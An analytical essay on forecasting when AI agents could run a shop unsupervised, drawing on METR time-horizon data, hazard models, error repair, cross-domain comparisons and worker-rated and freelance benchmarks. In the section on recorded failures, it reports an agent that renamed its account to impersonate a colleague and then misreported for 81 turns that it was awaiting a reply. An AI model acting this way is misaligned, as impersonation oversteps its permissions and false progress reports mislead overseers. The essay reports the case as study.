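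Differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length also affect horizons at higher success rates. When *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* refits the January data with a model that includes these differences, the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten.

A shop owner can't at first tell a falling hazard from a mixture of easy and hard businesses. In the invented example, the agent has a 47% chance of getting through the first 24 hours of work. If it does, the business is probably one of the easy ones, and the chance of getting through the next 24 hours is 72%. A trial period would be informative under either explanation. The difference matters when the agent fails, because starting again in the same business won't help if that business is too hard for it.

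### What repeated runs add

Giving an agent the same task several times can separate the two explanations. Under a constant hazard, completing a task twice is exactly as hard as completing one task of twice the length, since the agent is exposed to the same risk for the same time. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty. If the hazard rises within a task, two separate runs are easier than one double-length run, because the long run includes a dangerous second half. If the hazard falls, two runs are harder. In Zhao's model,

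$$P(\text{both runs succeed at length } t) = S\big(2^{1/k}\, t\big)$$

For tasks exactly as long as the 50% horizon, with a pooled slope of 0.8, both runs should succeed 36% of the time if the hazard is constant, 33% if *k* is 0.8, and 43% if *k* is 2. The pooled curve for single runs is the same in all three cases.

METR's runs succeed or fail together more often than a constant hazard predicts. Zhao cites a separate analysis that looked at four runs at a time. With a constant hazard, the horizon for succeeding in all four should be a quarter of the single-run horizon, but in the data it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4.

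Zhao's reanalysis of METR's March 2025 and January 2026 suites tested more than 600 combinations of model and method, and none gave statistically significant evidence of a falling hazard. Hazards may still fall, but this result removes the evidence that they do.

There is evidence of a rising hazard for some models. Runs launched together may share a technical glitch and so give the same result, which would look like a rising hazard, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. In that comparison, the average hazard rose with task length for all five leading models on the older suite, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and for three of the five models with enough data on the January suite. The January result is fragile. Using all pairs of runs on that suite, nine of ten leading models show a rising hazard, but none does when Zhao keeps only the tasks on which METR timed people.

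The result also depends on assumptions that METR's data can't verify. The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, the pooled curve must be log-logistic, and METR's choice of which tasks to rerun must not have depended on the results. Errors in the human times probably bias the result in the other direction, hiding some of the rise.

Even if the assumptions hold, the finding could mean either that agents become more error-prone as they work or that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time does, so that a task twice as long is more than twice as hard from the start. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task mostly end the same way. This suggests that agents fail more because they lack certain abilities than because they make random errors at a steady hourly rate.

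A 19% chance of getting through a month could mean that the agent has a 19% chance in every shop, or that it nearly always succeeds in about one shop in five and nearly always fails in the rest. Someone who opens a hundred small online shops would have about 19 left after a month in either case. But in the second case those shops would probably keep going, and someone with a single shop would want to know which kind it is before committing money to it.

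### Whether a longer task is more of the same

Any of these curves can be used to forecast months of operation only if a task that takes a person 167 hours behaves like a shorter task that runs for longer. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data can't test it, because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Zhao suggests testing it by cutting one long task off at several points, running each version repeatedly, and planting errors in some of the runs to see how the agent responds.

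The assumption suits a shop better than METR's tasks, because a shop's first week is part of its first month. The simulated shop Vending-Bench is therefore a more direct test. But a shop's hazard may not stay constant, because rent is due at the end of the month, a tax return is due at the end of the quarter, and the first Christmas may bring half the year's sales. The 27-hour figure comes from software tasks that include none of these events, so even if the curve had the right shape, it would start from the wrong hazard.

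Mistakes can also raise the risk of further mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task so simple that models could fail only in executing it. They gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best openly available model tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn also declined as the run went on, which is inconsistent with a constant hazard.

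Longer conversations are harder for models regardless of earlier mistakes, so Sinha and colleagues wrote the history themselves and varied how many of the earlier answers were wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were almost perfectly accurate after a long history with no errors, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained many. The likely cause is that models are trained to continue a text in the style in which it began, which makes them more likely to get sums wrong after a history full of wrong sums.

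Reasoning models didn't have this problem. Versions of Qwen3 that work through each turn in writing were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The leading agents now all reason this way, so the simplest form of the effect may have largely disappeared. But Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't look back at their earlier answers while reasoning, which may be why the mistakes did no harm. An agent running a shop, however, has to read its own notes to know what it ordered on Tuesday, and if the notes are wrong, even careful reasoning will start from a false stock count.

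Failures of this kind are common in recorded runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

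The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice and recover. It suggests that many long runs fail because of an early problem that was never fixed. Wang and colleagues also cite older results in which GPT-4's edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Difficult code may explain part of that gap, since it makes both the first failure and later ones more likely.

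### Errors that an agent can repair

The analysis so far treats any error as the end of the attempt. That suits a test with one check at the end better than it suits a shop. A fatal error, such as signing a lease the shop can't afford, ends the business. A recoverable error, such as ordering too much milk, does some damage but can be corrected.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the 27-hour agent makes errors at the constant rate of the half-life model, ln 2 / 27 per hour, or one every 39 hours of work on average. Suppose also that every error is recoverable and that the agent takes four hours on average to repair one. The share of time in which everything is in order is then

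$$\frac{39}{39 + 4} \approx 91\%$$

Over a working month, the agent makes about four errors and spends about 15 hours with something wrong. The half-life model gives the same agent a 1.4% chance of completing the month. The two estimates use the same error rate and differ only because the first assumes that errors get fixed, while the half-life model counts any error as failure of the whole month.

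A real business will have errors of both kinds. If only a fraction of errors is fatal, the half-life for fatal errors is 27 hours divided by that fraction. Ignoring the time that repairs take, this gives:

| Share of errors that are fatal | Chance of surviving 167 hours | Chance of surviving 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4% | practically zero |
| 45% | 15% | practically zero |
| 1 in 20 | 81% | 8% |
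| 1 in 100 | 96% | 60% |

Reducing the share of errors that are fatal from one in 20 to one in 100 raises the chance of survival as much as multiplying the time horizon by five. For a 99% chance of surviving the month, no more than about one error in 430 could be fatal.

Many errors become fatal only if nobody deals with them. An unpaid bill, for example, is harmless for a week but may close the shop after three months. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is free of errors, contains an error that can still be repaired, or has failed irreversibly. They assume that each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error and a 5% chance of making an existing error irreversible. If the chance of repair per step rises from zero to 25%, the chance of surviving 100 steps rises from about 10% to about 60%.

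The result is similar for the 27-hour agent if an unrepaired error has a 5% chance per hour of causing the business to fail. The business survives the month 3% of the time if the agent never repairs anything, 52% if repairs take about four hours, and 82% if they take about one hour. Noticing errors quickly can therefore matter as much as avoiding them.

These illustrations probably overstate how well the agent would do, because METR's success rates already include repairs. An agent that breaks its own program and fixes it before finishing counts as successful, so the error rate of ln 2 / 27 per hour covers only errors that the agent did not fix before it handed in its work. Treating these errors as recoverable assumes that running a shop gives the agent further chances to notice them, such as a reminder from a supplier or a bank balance that doesn't match the books. It does, but the agent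 has to use those chances without help, since a correction by an employee would end unsupervised operation.

Agents repair only some of their errors unaided. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded attempts at computer tasks. Agents recovered from 55% of their errors in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps, although some recoveries took dozens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its desktop errors, against 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Small models can do much worse. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B recovered from 19% of its erroneous steps.

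The 45% row of the table corresponds to the desktop result if every error the agent fails to repair is fatal. The chance of surviving the month is then only 15%, even though the agent repairs more than half of its errors. In a shop, however, most unrepaired errors would only cost money, and nobody has measured what share would force the shop to close.

Repairing only some errors helped little in the tasks that Duan and colleagues studied. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none. A single remaining error often causes an agent to fail a test that checks the final result. A shop can stay open with several unresolved errors, so partial recovery would probably be more useful there than it was in these tasks.

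Training can also make agents better at recovering from errors. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports that noticing an inherited error and repairing its consequences are separate difficulties for agents. Training a model on examples of successful recovery raised its recovery score from 20% to 35%, while the same amount of training on ordinary successful attempts raised it only to 24%. Developers could therefore make agents much better at running businesses by working on recovery directly, and a forecast based only on the software trend might miss part of that gain.

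Errors cost money even when the agent repairs all of them. A shop with four errors a month can afford them if each costs a day's profit. If each costs a week's profit, they use up nearly all the shop's profit, and one bad month can leave it unable to pay its rent.

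## METR's comparison of different kinds of task

METR's 27-hour horizon is for software tasks, and most of an agent's work in a shop would be of other kinds. To apply the software trend to other work, a forecaster needs the horizon ratio, which is the time horizon on software tasks divided by the time horizon on that work. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour software task and the same chance of completing a 27-minute bookkeeping task, its horizon ratio for bookkeeping is 60.

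METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) was the first systematic attempt to estimate time horizons on tasks outside METR's own suite. It found that horizons grew at similar rates in most of the fields it covered, but their lengths differed greatly between fields.

### Estimating horizons from existing tests

METR used nine existing benchmarks, which are published tests that developers use to compare models, and ran almost no new experiments. Each benchmark had to have public scores for many leading models and allow at least a rough estimate of how long its tasks take people. The tasks included contest mathematics, science questions, operating a computer, answering questions about videos, and driving with Tesla's self-driving software.

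Many of the benchmarks had no recorded human times, so METR had to estimate them. For one set of maths problems, Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, attempted 28 and got 24 right. The times for programming puzzles came from job interview practice, in which easy, medium and hard puzzles had taken about 8, 20 and 40 minutes. For some tests, METR also divided the human time by the share of people who succeeded, to get the time per success. A two-minute task that half of people can do would count as four minutes.

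Most developers publish only an overall percentage for each model, whereas METR's curve has two unknowns, the horizon *h* and the slope β. When METR had only the percentage, it borrowed the average slope from its software tasks and searched for the horizon at which the curve predicts the model's score. It also had to allow for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, the curve becomes

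$$p = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

OSWorld, a test of simple desktop computer tasks, provides a rough example of this method. People succeed at about 72% of its tasks and, according to Epoch AI, take a median of 112 seconds. Dividing that median by the success rate gives an adjusted human time of about 155 seconds. The best system at the time of Epoch AI's 2025 article scored 42.5%. If every task took 155 seconds, the borrowed slope would give that system a horizon of about 110 seconds. METR's actual calculation uses the whole spread of task lengths.

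METR checked the shortcut on its own software tasks, where it could compare the results with horizons calculated from detailed data. The two were always within a factor of two of each other, and usually within 25%. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, because success there falls much more steeply as problems get longer. The shortcut turned a modest improvement in strong models into a huge increase in their horizons, which exaggerated the growth rate. This is a serious weakness for forecasting, since forecast dates depend mainly on the growth rate.

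### Similar growth from very different starting points

On software, mathematics and science questions, METR found horizons of between 50 and somewhat over 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months. Horizons doubled faster, about every three months, on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest.

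Time horizons on computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, so they were about two years behind. At one doubling every four months, two years is six doublings, or a factor of 64, which is within the 40 to 100 range.

None of the fields showed growth clearly slower than exponential, so it is unlikely that METR found an exponential trend merely because it chose software. But the evidence still comes almost entirely from tests that are easy to run and score, and therefore easy to train for. METR also suspects that people tend to publish benchmarks in fields where models are about to improve. The benchmarks leave out most of the skills used in management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Management skills would have been the most useful to include for judging whether agents can run a shop.

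### Computer use and driving

An agent that runs a business may have to use supplier websites, booking systems and accounting programs designed for people. A two-minute time horizon on such work would severely limit the agent, even if it could complete software tasks that take people hours.

Much of the difficulty in 2025 seems to have been mechanical. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of them, often after the agent had written a detailed and correct plan. METR doubts that this is the whole explanation, because horizons were about as short on WebArena, where agents can read the structure of a web page instead of looking at a picture of it. But to the extent that clicking is the problem, the short horizon is weak evidence about an agent's business decisions. An owner could often avoid the problem by connecting the agent directly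 to the till and the supplier's ordering system.

The ratio of 40 to 100 is also too old to use as a current estimate. Epoch AI expected the best OSWorld score to rise from a little over 40% to more than 85% by the end of 2025. In the simplified calculation above, a score of 85% corresponds to a horizon of 19 minutes, about ten times the starting value. That would be 3.4 doublings in less than a year, faster than METR's trend for software. Even at four months per doubling, the horizon would reach about an hour after 20 months, and an agent with a one-hour horizon should score about 94% on tasks this short. OSWorld would then be too easy to measure further progress.

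At least one user has noticed the improvement. *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes running a personal agent on Anthropic's models and finding OpenAI's new model "a generation ahead" at using a computer. This is one person's impression after about a week, so it can't be used to calculate a new ratio.

Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a horizon that doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate, six doublings would take ten years, compared with less than two years at the 3.6-month doubling time METR reports for software. METR counted an hour of driving without a takeover by the driver as success on a one-hour task. It took the average time between takeovers from a website that collects reports from Tesla drivers, and converted it into a 50% horizon by assuming that the chance of a takeover stayed the same throughout a drive.

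The driving result is especially relevant to running a business because failure is defined in a very similar way. A drive stops counting as a success when the driver takes over, just as a business stops running unsupervised when an employee corrects the agent. The driving data are also the only data in the comparison that come from everyday use instead of a benchmark. However, METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, and Waymo doesn't publish the necessary figures. Tesla owners may also switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. The 20-month figure therefore describes only Tesla's product, and the best self-driving systems may be improving at a different pace.

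### When length does not measure difficulty

Time horizons make sense only if longer tasks are harder for AI, but video length had little effect on how well models answered questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, although the longest videos in the test last an hour. METR left such results out of its main comparison.

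One possible explanation was that long videos contain more irrelevant footage. To test this, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks which parts of a video are needed for the answer. Doubling the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the data were compatible with no effect. METR suspects that a short question requires about the same number of steps however long the video is.

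A person can skip through an hour of film and find the answer in minutes, so a video's length doesn't measure how long the task takes a person. These results therefore show only that the amount of material is a poor substitute for human time. The price of a job may be another poor substitute. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to what the client paid. METR found this surprising because the work resembles other software tests in which task length matters.

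If each day at a shop depends little on the days before it, the length of time the shop has been running is also a poor substitute for the time a task takes a human. The two-hundredth bread order is no harder than the second, but each order is another chance to get the amount wrong.

### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much their tasks differ from ordinary work by rating them for messiness. They listed 16 features that real work often has and test tasks often lack, and gave each task one point for every feature that applied. The features include limited resources, a novel situation, an environment that changes while the agent works, and results that a program alone can't score. They rated every task except the single-step ones that take a person less than a minute. The average score was 3.2 out of 16.

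Using these ratings, Kwa and colleagues found that agents do worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but improve on both at a similar pace. They found no sign of a plateau in the messier group. The similar pace is the most direct evidence that the features of real work lower the horizon without slowing its growth.

However, the evidence covers only a narrow range of messiness. The average score is 3.2, so even the messier group consists largely of tasks that lack most of the 16 features. A shop gets three points from the four features named above alone, because its money is limited, its stock and prices change, and no program can score its management. Kwa and colleagues say that their checks don't rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job, and running a shop is even less like their tasks than that job is.

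Kwa and colleagues also read records of failed attempts. Repeating an action that didn't work accounted for 12 of 31 failures by an older version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because o1 failed on harder tasks. The researchers noticed that agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information that nobody had given them. A shopkeeper faces both problems, since sales can fall without a clear reason and a supplier may not mention a planned price rise until asked.

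Missing context can make even very short tasks impossible for a model. Epoch AI gives the example of email. Models can write a good reply faster than any person, yet people still write most of their own. The article discusses why a model couldn't have answered several emails its author received over a year. The model would have had to know whether the author wanted a job and was free to talk to reply to one email, and what two people had discussed about a project to follow up on it. An agent in charge of a shop would have this problem less often, because it makes the decisions itself and can record them, but it still wouldn't know what a customer and an employee agreed at the counter.

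### Work that passes a test and work that people accept

Automatic scoring can show whether repaired code produces the right output, but usually not whether the code is easy to maintain or follows the project's conventions. A human reviewer may therefore reject code that passes every test.

SWE-bench is a benchmark made from real fixes to open-source software. An agent passes if its change satisfies the project's tests. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites METR's finding that the projects' maintainers would reject many of these passing changes.

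Kwa and colleagues found that horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's suite. They suspect that the human times for the easiest repairs were too short, which would make weaker models' horizons too low and the growth too fast. A forecast based on the 70-day figure would therefore probably assume growth that is too fast. It would also rely on a benchmark whose passing solutions reviewers often reject.

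METR's curve gives a rough estimate of the drop in horizon that stricter review could cause. Suppose an agent has a 27-hour horizon under automatic scoring, and reviewers accept the same share of its passing work at every task length.

| Share of passing work that reviewers accept | 50% horizon under human review |
|---|---|
| 100% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 15 hours |
| 60% | 4.2 hours |
| 50% | none |

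If reviewers accept 60% of the work that passes the tests, the agent must pass 83% of the time to have its work accepted half the time. It can do that only on tasks 2.7 doublings shorter, which means a delay of about ten months at the November pace. If reviewers accept only 50%, the agent would have to pass every time, and no task is short enough for that. The delay would be shorter if newer models also write more acceptable code. It would be longer for longer projects if they contain more that the tests don't check, which seems likely.

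Human reviewers also set a high standard outside such benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models that top its index of AI capabilities.

In a shop, automatic checks cover even less of what matters. A program can confirm that an order for 40 jars of honey went out and that the payment cleared, but it can't check whether 40 was a sensible number until the shop has sold the jars or thrown them away.

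### Tasks that call for judgement

In November 2026, METR added open-ended tasks whose answers no program can check. Kinniment and colleagues chose them because they matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI abilities, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

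These results suggest that the 27-hour horizon doesn't extend to work that is mostly deciding what is good. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. He welcomed the new tasks but thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

How bad the first result is depends on how many designs by human applicants or new colleagues METR's staff would find useful. People who build tests for a living may well reject most outside proposals. The result also says very little about the rate of improvement, because a score of zero can hide a great deal of progress. On a curve with METR's usual slope, an agent's success rate depends on its horizon as follows:

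| Horizon as a share of the task's length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | 0.25% |
| One hundredth | 1.8% |
| One tenth | 12% |
| Equal | 50% |

If METR's staff looked at 20 designs, they would probably find no useful ones in either of the first two cases, although the horizon is ten times longer in the second. If horizons on this kind of work grew tenfold a year, as they have on software, two years of steady progress could raise the result from almost zero to 12%, and one more year would raise it to 50%. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* similarly warns that ability to come up with research ideas may build up without making models noticeably more useful, and then seem to appear suddenly, so it recommends scoring partial progress. But a result of zero is equally consistent with no progress, so the November result can't support a forecast in either direction.

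Judging a philosophical argument is also a strange substitute for judging a business decision, because a shopkeeper eventually sees sales figures, while nobody ever learns the correct score for the argument. An agent running a shop with quick sales and small orders may get enough feedback to make up for weak judgement, but if it signs a five-year lease, it gets almost no feedback on that decision until it is too late.

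### A constant ratio or slower growth

For a forecast, the size of a field's lag behind software matters less than how fast its time horizons grow. If horizons in both fields double at the same rate, the ratio of software horizons to the other field's stays constant, and the delay is the same for every target. If the other field's horizons double more slowly, the ratio keeps rising, and the delay is longer for more distant targets.

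Let *R* be the present horizon ratio, *H* the present software horizon and *T* the target. If the software horizon doubles every *D* months and the other horizon every *E* months, the other horizon reaches the target later than the software horizon by

$$\text{delay} = E\log_2 R + (E-D)\log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{H}\right)$$

When *E* equals *D*, the second term disappears, so the delay no longer depends on the target. The table gives the delay for a software horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months and an invented horizon ratio of 50.

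| Target | Delay if the other horizon also doubles every 3.6 months | Delay if it doubles every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, a working day | 20 months | 34 months |
| 167 hours, a working month | 20 months | 50 months |
| 2,000 hours, a working year | 20 months | 63 months |

With equal growth, even a ratio of 50 adds a delay of less than two years. Getting the ratio wrong by a factor of two would shift every date in that column by only 3.6 months. With the same starting horizon, the slower doubling time adds 30 months to the delay for a working month and 43 months to the delay for a working year.

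A field can also catch up, which lowers the ratio. Epoch AI in effect predicted this for computer use, because its expectation for OSWorld required horizons on computer use to double faster than horizons on software. METR had too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. It also says it doesn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is a constant factor or a difference in growth rate.

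The similar pace on messy and clean tasks supports a constant ratio, as does the similar pace on computer use and software. Tesla's slow progress is evidence for a rising ratio. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that records of work inside AI companies also show slower growth, with a gap that widened between June and October 2026. Four months is a short time for such a comparison. In the slower case in the table, the ratio would rise from 50 to about 73 in four months, a change that the usual errors in horizon estimates could easily hide or imitate. After a year it would be about 160, which would be much easier to distinguish from a constant ratio.

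Nobody can yet work out the ratio for shopkeeping from a description of the work. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched METR's records for measurable features of tasks that explain why agents are so much better at some than at others. It found little or no support for any of the explanations it tested, though its author attributes this mostly to the method and the limited data. AI can also master similar-looking kinds of work at very different times. Computers surpassed the best human players at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. An estimate for shops therefore has to come from measuring agents as they do paid work and run businesses, at times far enough apart to show whether they are improving as fast at this work as at software.

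## Worker-rated tasks and freelance projects outside software

A time horizon is useful only where AI fails more often on tasks that take people longer. That pattern is clear in METR's software tasks but barely present in its questions about videos. Most of the work in a shop resembles neither. An owner writes staff rotas, bills and emails to suppliers, and occasionally needs a poster or an advertisement. In two large collections of work like this, how long a task takes people is a poor guide to whether AI succeeds.

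### What experienced workers would accept

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. They kept the tasks, about 63% of the catalogue, that GPT-4 estimated a language model could shorten by at least 10%. GPT-5 turned these into concrete assignments of roughly 150 words, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words. The results cover 12,078 assignments based on 6,648 tasks.

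Some of the assignments could arise in a small business. In one, a restaurant's till has broken and the waiter must write three bills for one table, with a happy-hour discount and different taxes on food and alcohol. In another, the manager of a 150-room hotel has to plan a weekend's shifts within 760 hours of labour while two housekeepers are off.

People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. Answers rated 1 to 3 needed substantial or complete rework, and those rated 4 to 6 were useful after editing. A 7 meant that a manager could use the answer unedited, an 8 meant that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better. Mertens and colleagues counted 7 or more as success, which suits unsupervised operation because nobody would be there to edit. The raters also estimated how long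 each assignment would take a person, and the median was 2.75 hours.

Across 60,845 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Task length made little difference. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the best models puts the success rate in spring 2024 at 67% for six-minute tasks, 57% for tasks of median length and 44% for tasks of five full days. That is a drop of 23 percentage points over a 1,200-fold increase in length. Over the same range, an agent whose success rate fell as steeply as is typical on METR's software tasks would drop from 67% to less than 1%.

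In 11 of the 22 groups of occupations, longer tasks were not detectably harder. Length did matter in management, but a tenfold increase lowered performance by only about 7 points.

The models improved at a similar pace on short and long tasks, with success rates rising by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The best ones succeeded on about 60% of 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and on more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Extending this trend to 2030 gives success rates of 88 to 97%, depending on task length, or 78 to 91% for work better than an average employee's. Mertens and colleagues regard the projection as an upper bound, because it assumes that progress continues at the recent pace and they doubt that computing power can keep growing as it has. Even at those rates, an agent with 20 such tasks a week would produce unusable work anywhere from about once a fortnight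 to two or three times a week.

### What a shallow curve does to the horizon

For the best models, the fitted curve is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.438 + 0.411\,R - 0.308\,\log_{10} t$$

where *p* is the probability of success, *R* is the model's release date in years since January 2023, and *t* is human time in minutes. For a model from August 2025, with *R* at 2.6, the 50% horizon comes to about 1,300 hours, or nearly eight working months. The 80% horizon of the same model is less than five minutes.

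Taken literally, such a model would succeed at half of all eight-month jobs but fewer than four in five ten-minute ones. GPT-5, released that month, had a software horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The figures are strange because the curve is so flat that it crosses 50% at a task length far beyond almost all the data. Only 1% of the tasks in the survey were longer than about five days.

A flat curve also turns small gains in success into enormous gains in horizon. If the log-odds of success fall by *b* for every tenfold increase in length, then a gain of Δ in the log-odds multiplies the horizon by $10^{\Delta/b}$. One year of progress in the survey is worth 0.411, which lifts a 60% success rate to 69%. The same improvement looks very different at different slopes:

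| Slope *b* | Growth in horizon when success rises from 60% to 69% |
|---|---|
| 2.0, typical of one agent on METR's software tasks | 1.6 times |
| 0.308, best models on worker-rated tasks | 22 times |
| 0.1, an invented, almost flat curve | 13,000 times |

Mertens and colleagues report that task length doubles every 2.7 months, or grows 22-fold a year. The same trend amounts to a gain of about nine percentage points a year in success rate, even though the doubling time is shorter than the 3.6 months METR found for software in November 2026. Mertens and colleagues recommend tracking the success rate instead.

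The failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve when a barely sufficient answer counted as success, and 3.2 to 4.5 years when only a better-than-average answer did. The horizon nevertheless doubled faster under the stricter standard, every 1.6 months compared with every 2.7 months under the lenient one. Comparing only doubling times would therefore suggest that models were improving faster under the stricter standard, even though their failure rate was falling more slowly.

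The horizon is also very sensitive to choices in the analysis. If models succeed on 60% of tasks of median length, the slope of 0.27 that Mertens and colleagues found across all models gives a 50% horizon of about 87 hours. When they allowed for differences between occupations, the slope fell to 0.17, which would put the horizon at about 670 hours. If more generous raters had accepted 65% of the answers instead of 60%, the horizon with the slope of 0.27 would be 540 hours.

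Nguyen and Fithian give a simple check for this problem. It takes an older AI and a newer one with a much longer horizon, and compares their success rates at both horizons. Between May 2024 and August 2025, the horizon on worker-rated tasks grew about 40-fold, from 32 hours to 1,300, but the newer models' success rate was only about 12 percentage points higher at either length. On METR's suite, a 40-fold increase would mean the newer model usually succeeds at task lengths where the older one usually fails.

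### Is the work easy, or only the written answer?

If the flat curve describes real work, owners can't count on AI learning to do short jobs before long ones. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, in contrast to waves, in which AI suddenly becomes able to do tasks of a particular length. In their model, the slope depends on how quickly the number of dependent steps grows with a task's length, compared with how much tasks vary in difficulty for other reasons. A flat curve could therefore mean that a week's work rarely contains a week-long chain of dependent steps, or that length matters less than other sources of difficulty.

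The paper suggests that METR's curve is steeper because software tasks are more deterministic. If so, the survey's slope should have been steeper in computer and mathematical occupations than in management. It was 0.29, almost the same as in management, which is some evidence against that explanation. The survey's format seems a likelier cause of the difference from METR's curve.

One assignment that raters expected to take a week was to plan a nine-month programme to train future supervisors at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, two sites, a union and a budget of $150,000. Someone spending a week on this would presumably talk to the supervisors and the union. The models wrote at most 700 words, and a rater judged whether the text seemed good enough. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit should hurt answers to long tasks and so make the curve steeper. Missing detail does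 have that effect, but a short plan also has fewer visible ways to fail than the programme itself.

If one treats the written answer as the work, the curve gives contradictory estimates of the chance that a model completes a month's work. For a model from August 2025, it implies a 57% chance of success on one 167-hour task, which is a working month. It also implies a 66% chance on an eight-hour task, so the chance of succeeding on 21 of those in a row, also a month's work, is about 0.02%. The 57% makes sense as the chance that an experienced person would accept a page written about a month's work.

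Raters can miss mistakes, too. In the restaurant example, two of the bills were supposed to split the $6 discounted calamari, but one model charged the full $6 on both. One rejected hotel plan stated that it met the labour limit but didn't add up the hours. The raters caught these errors, but a less careful reader could easily have passed the hotel plan, and an unsupervised agent would not have discovered the problem until Saturday.

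The raters guessed how long tasks would take, mostly after reading the answers, and errors in these guesses probably flatten the curve as well. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical guess would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's slope, which they consider implausible. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code, so gaps of this size do occur, depending on who is assumed to do the job. But errors this large would have to be typical, so mistimed tasks are unlikely to be the main explanation.

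### Freelance projects with known hours and prices

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, built the second collection, the Remote Labor Index, from work that freelancers had already finished. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, collected 550 projects and kept 240, including some from outside Upwork. Each project includes a client's brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished product.

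The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The professionals reported their own hours and prices, so the times are more reliable than the survey's guesses. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median price was $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

Three trained evaluators compare each AI product with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. This test is stricter than asking whether a text is good enough, because evaluators can see the professional's version and open the files.

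When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. GPT-5 completed 1.7%. About 46% of the agents' products were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and some had more than one of these problems. Failures included videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image creation, report writing and simple data visualisation.

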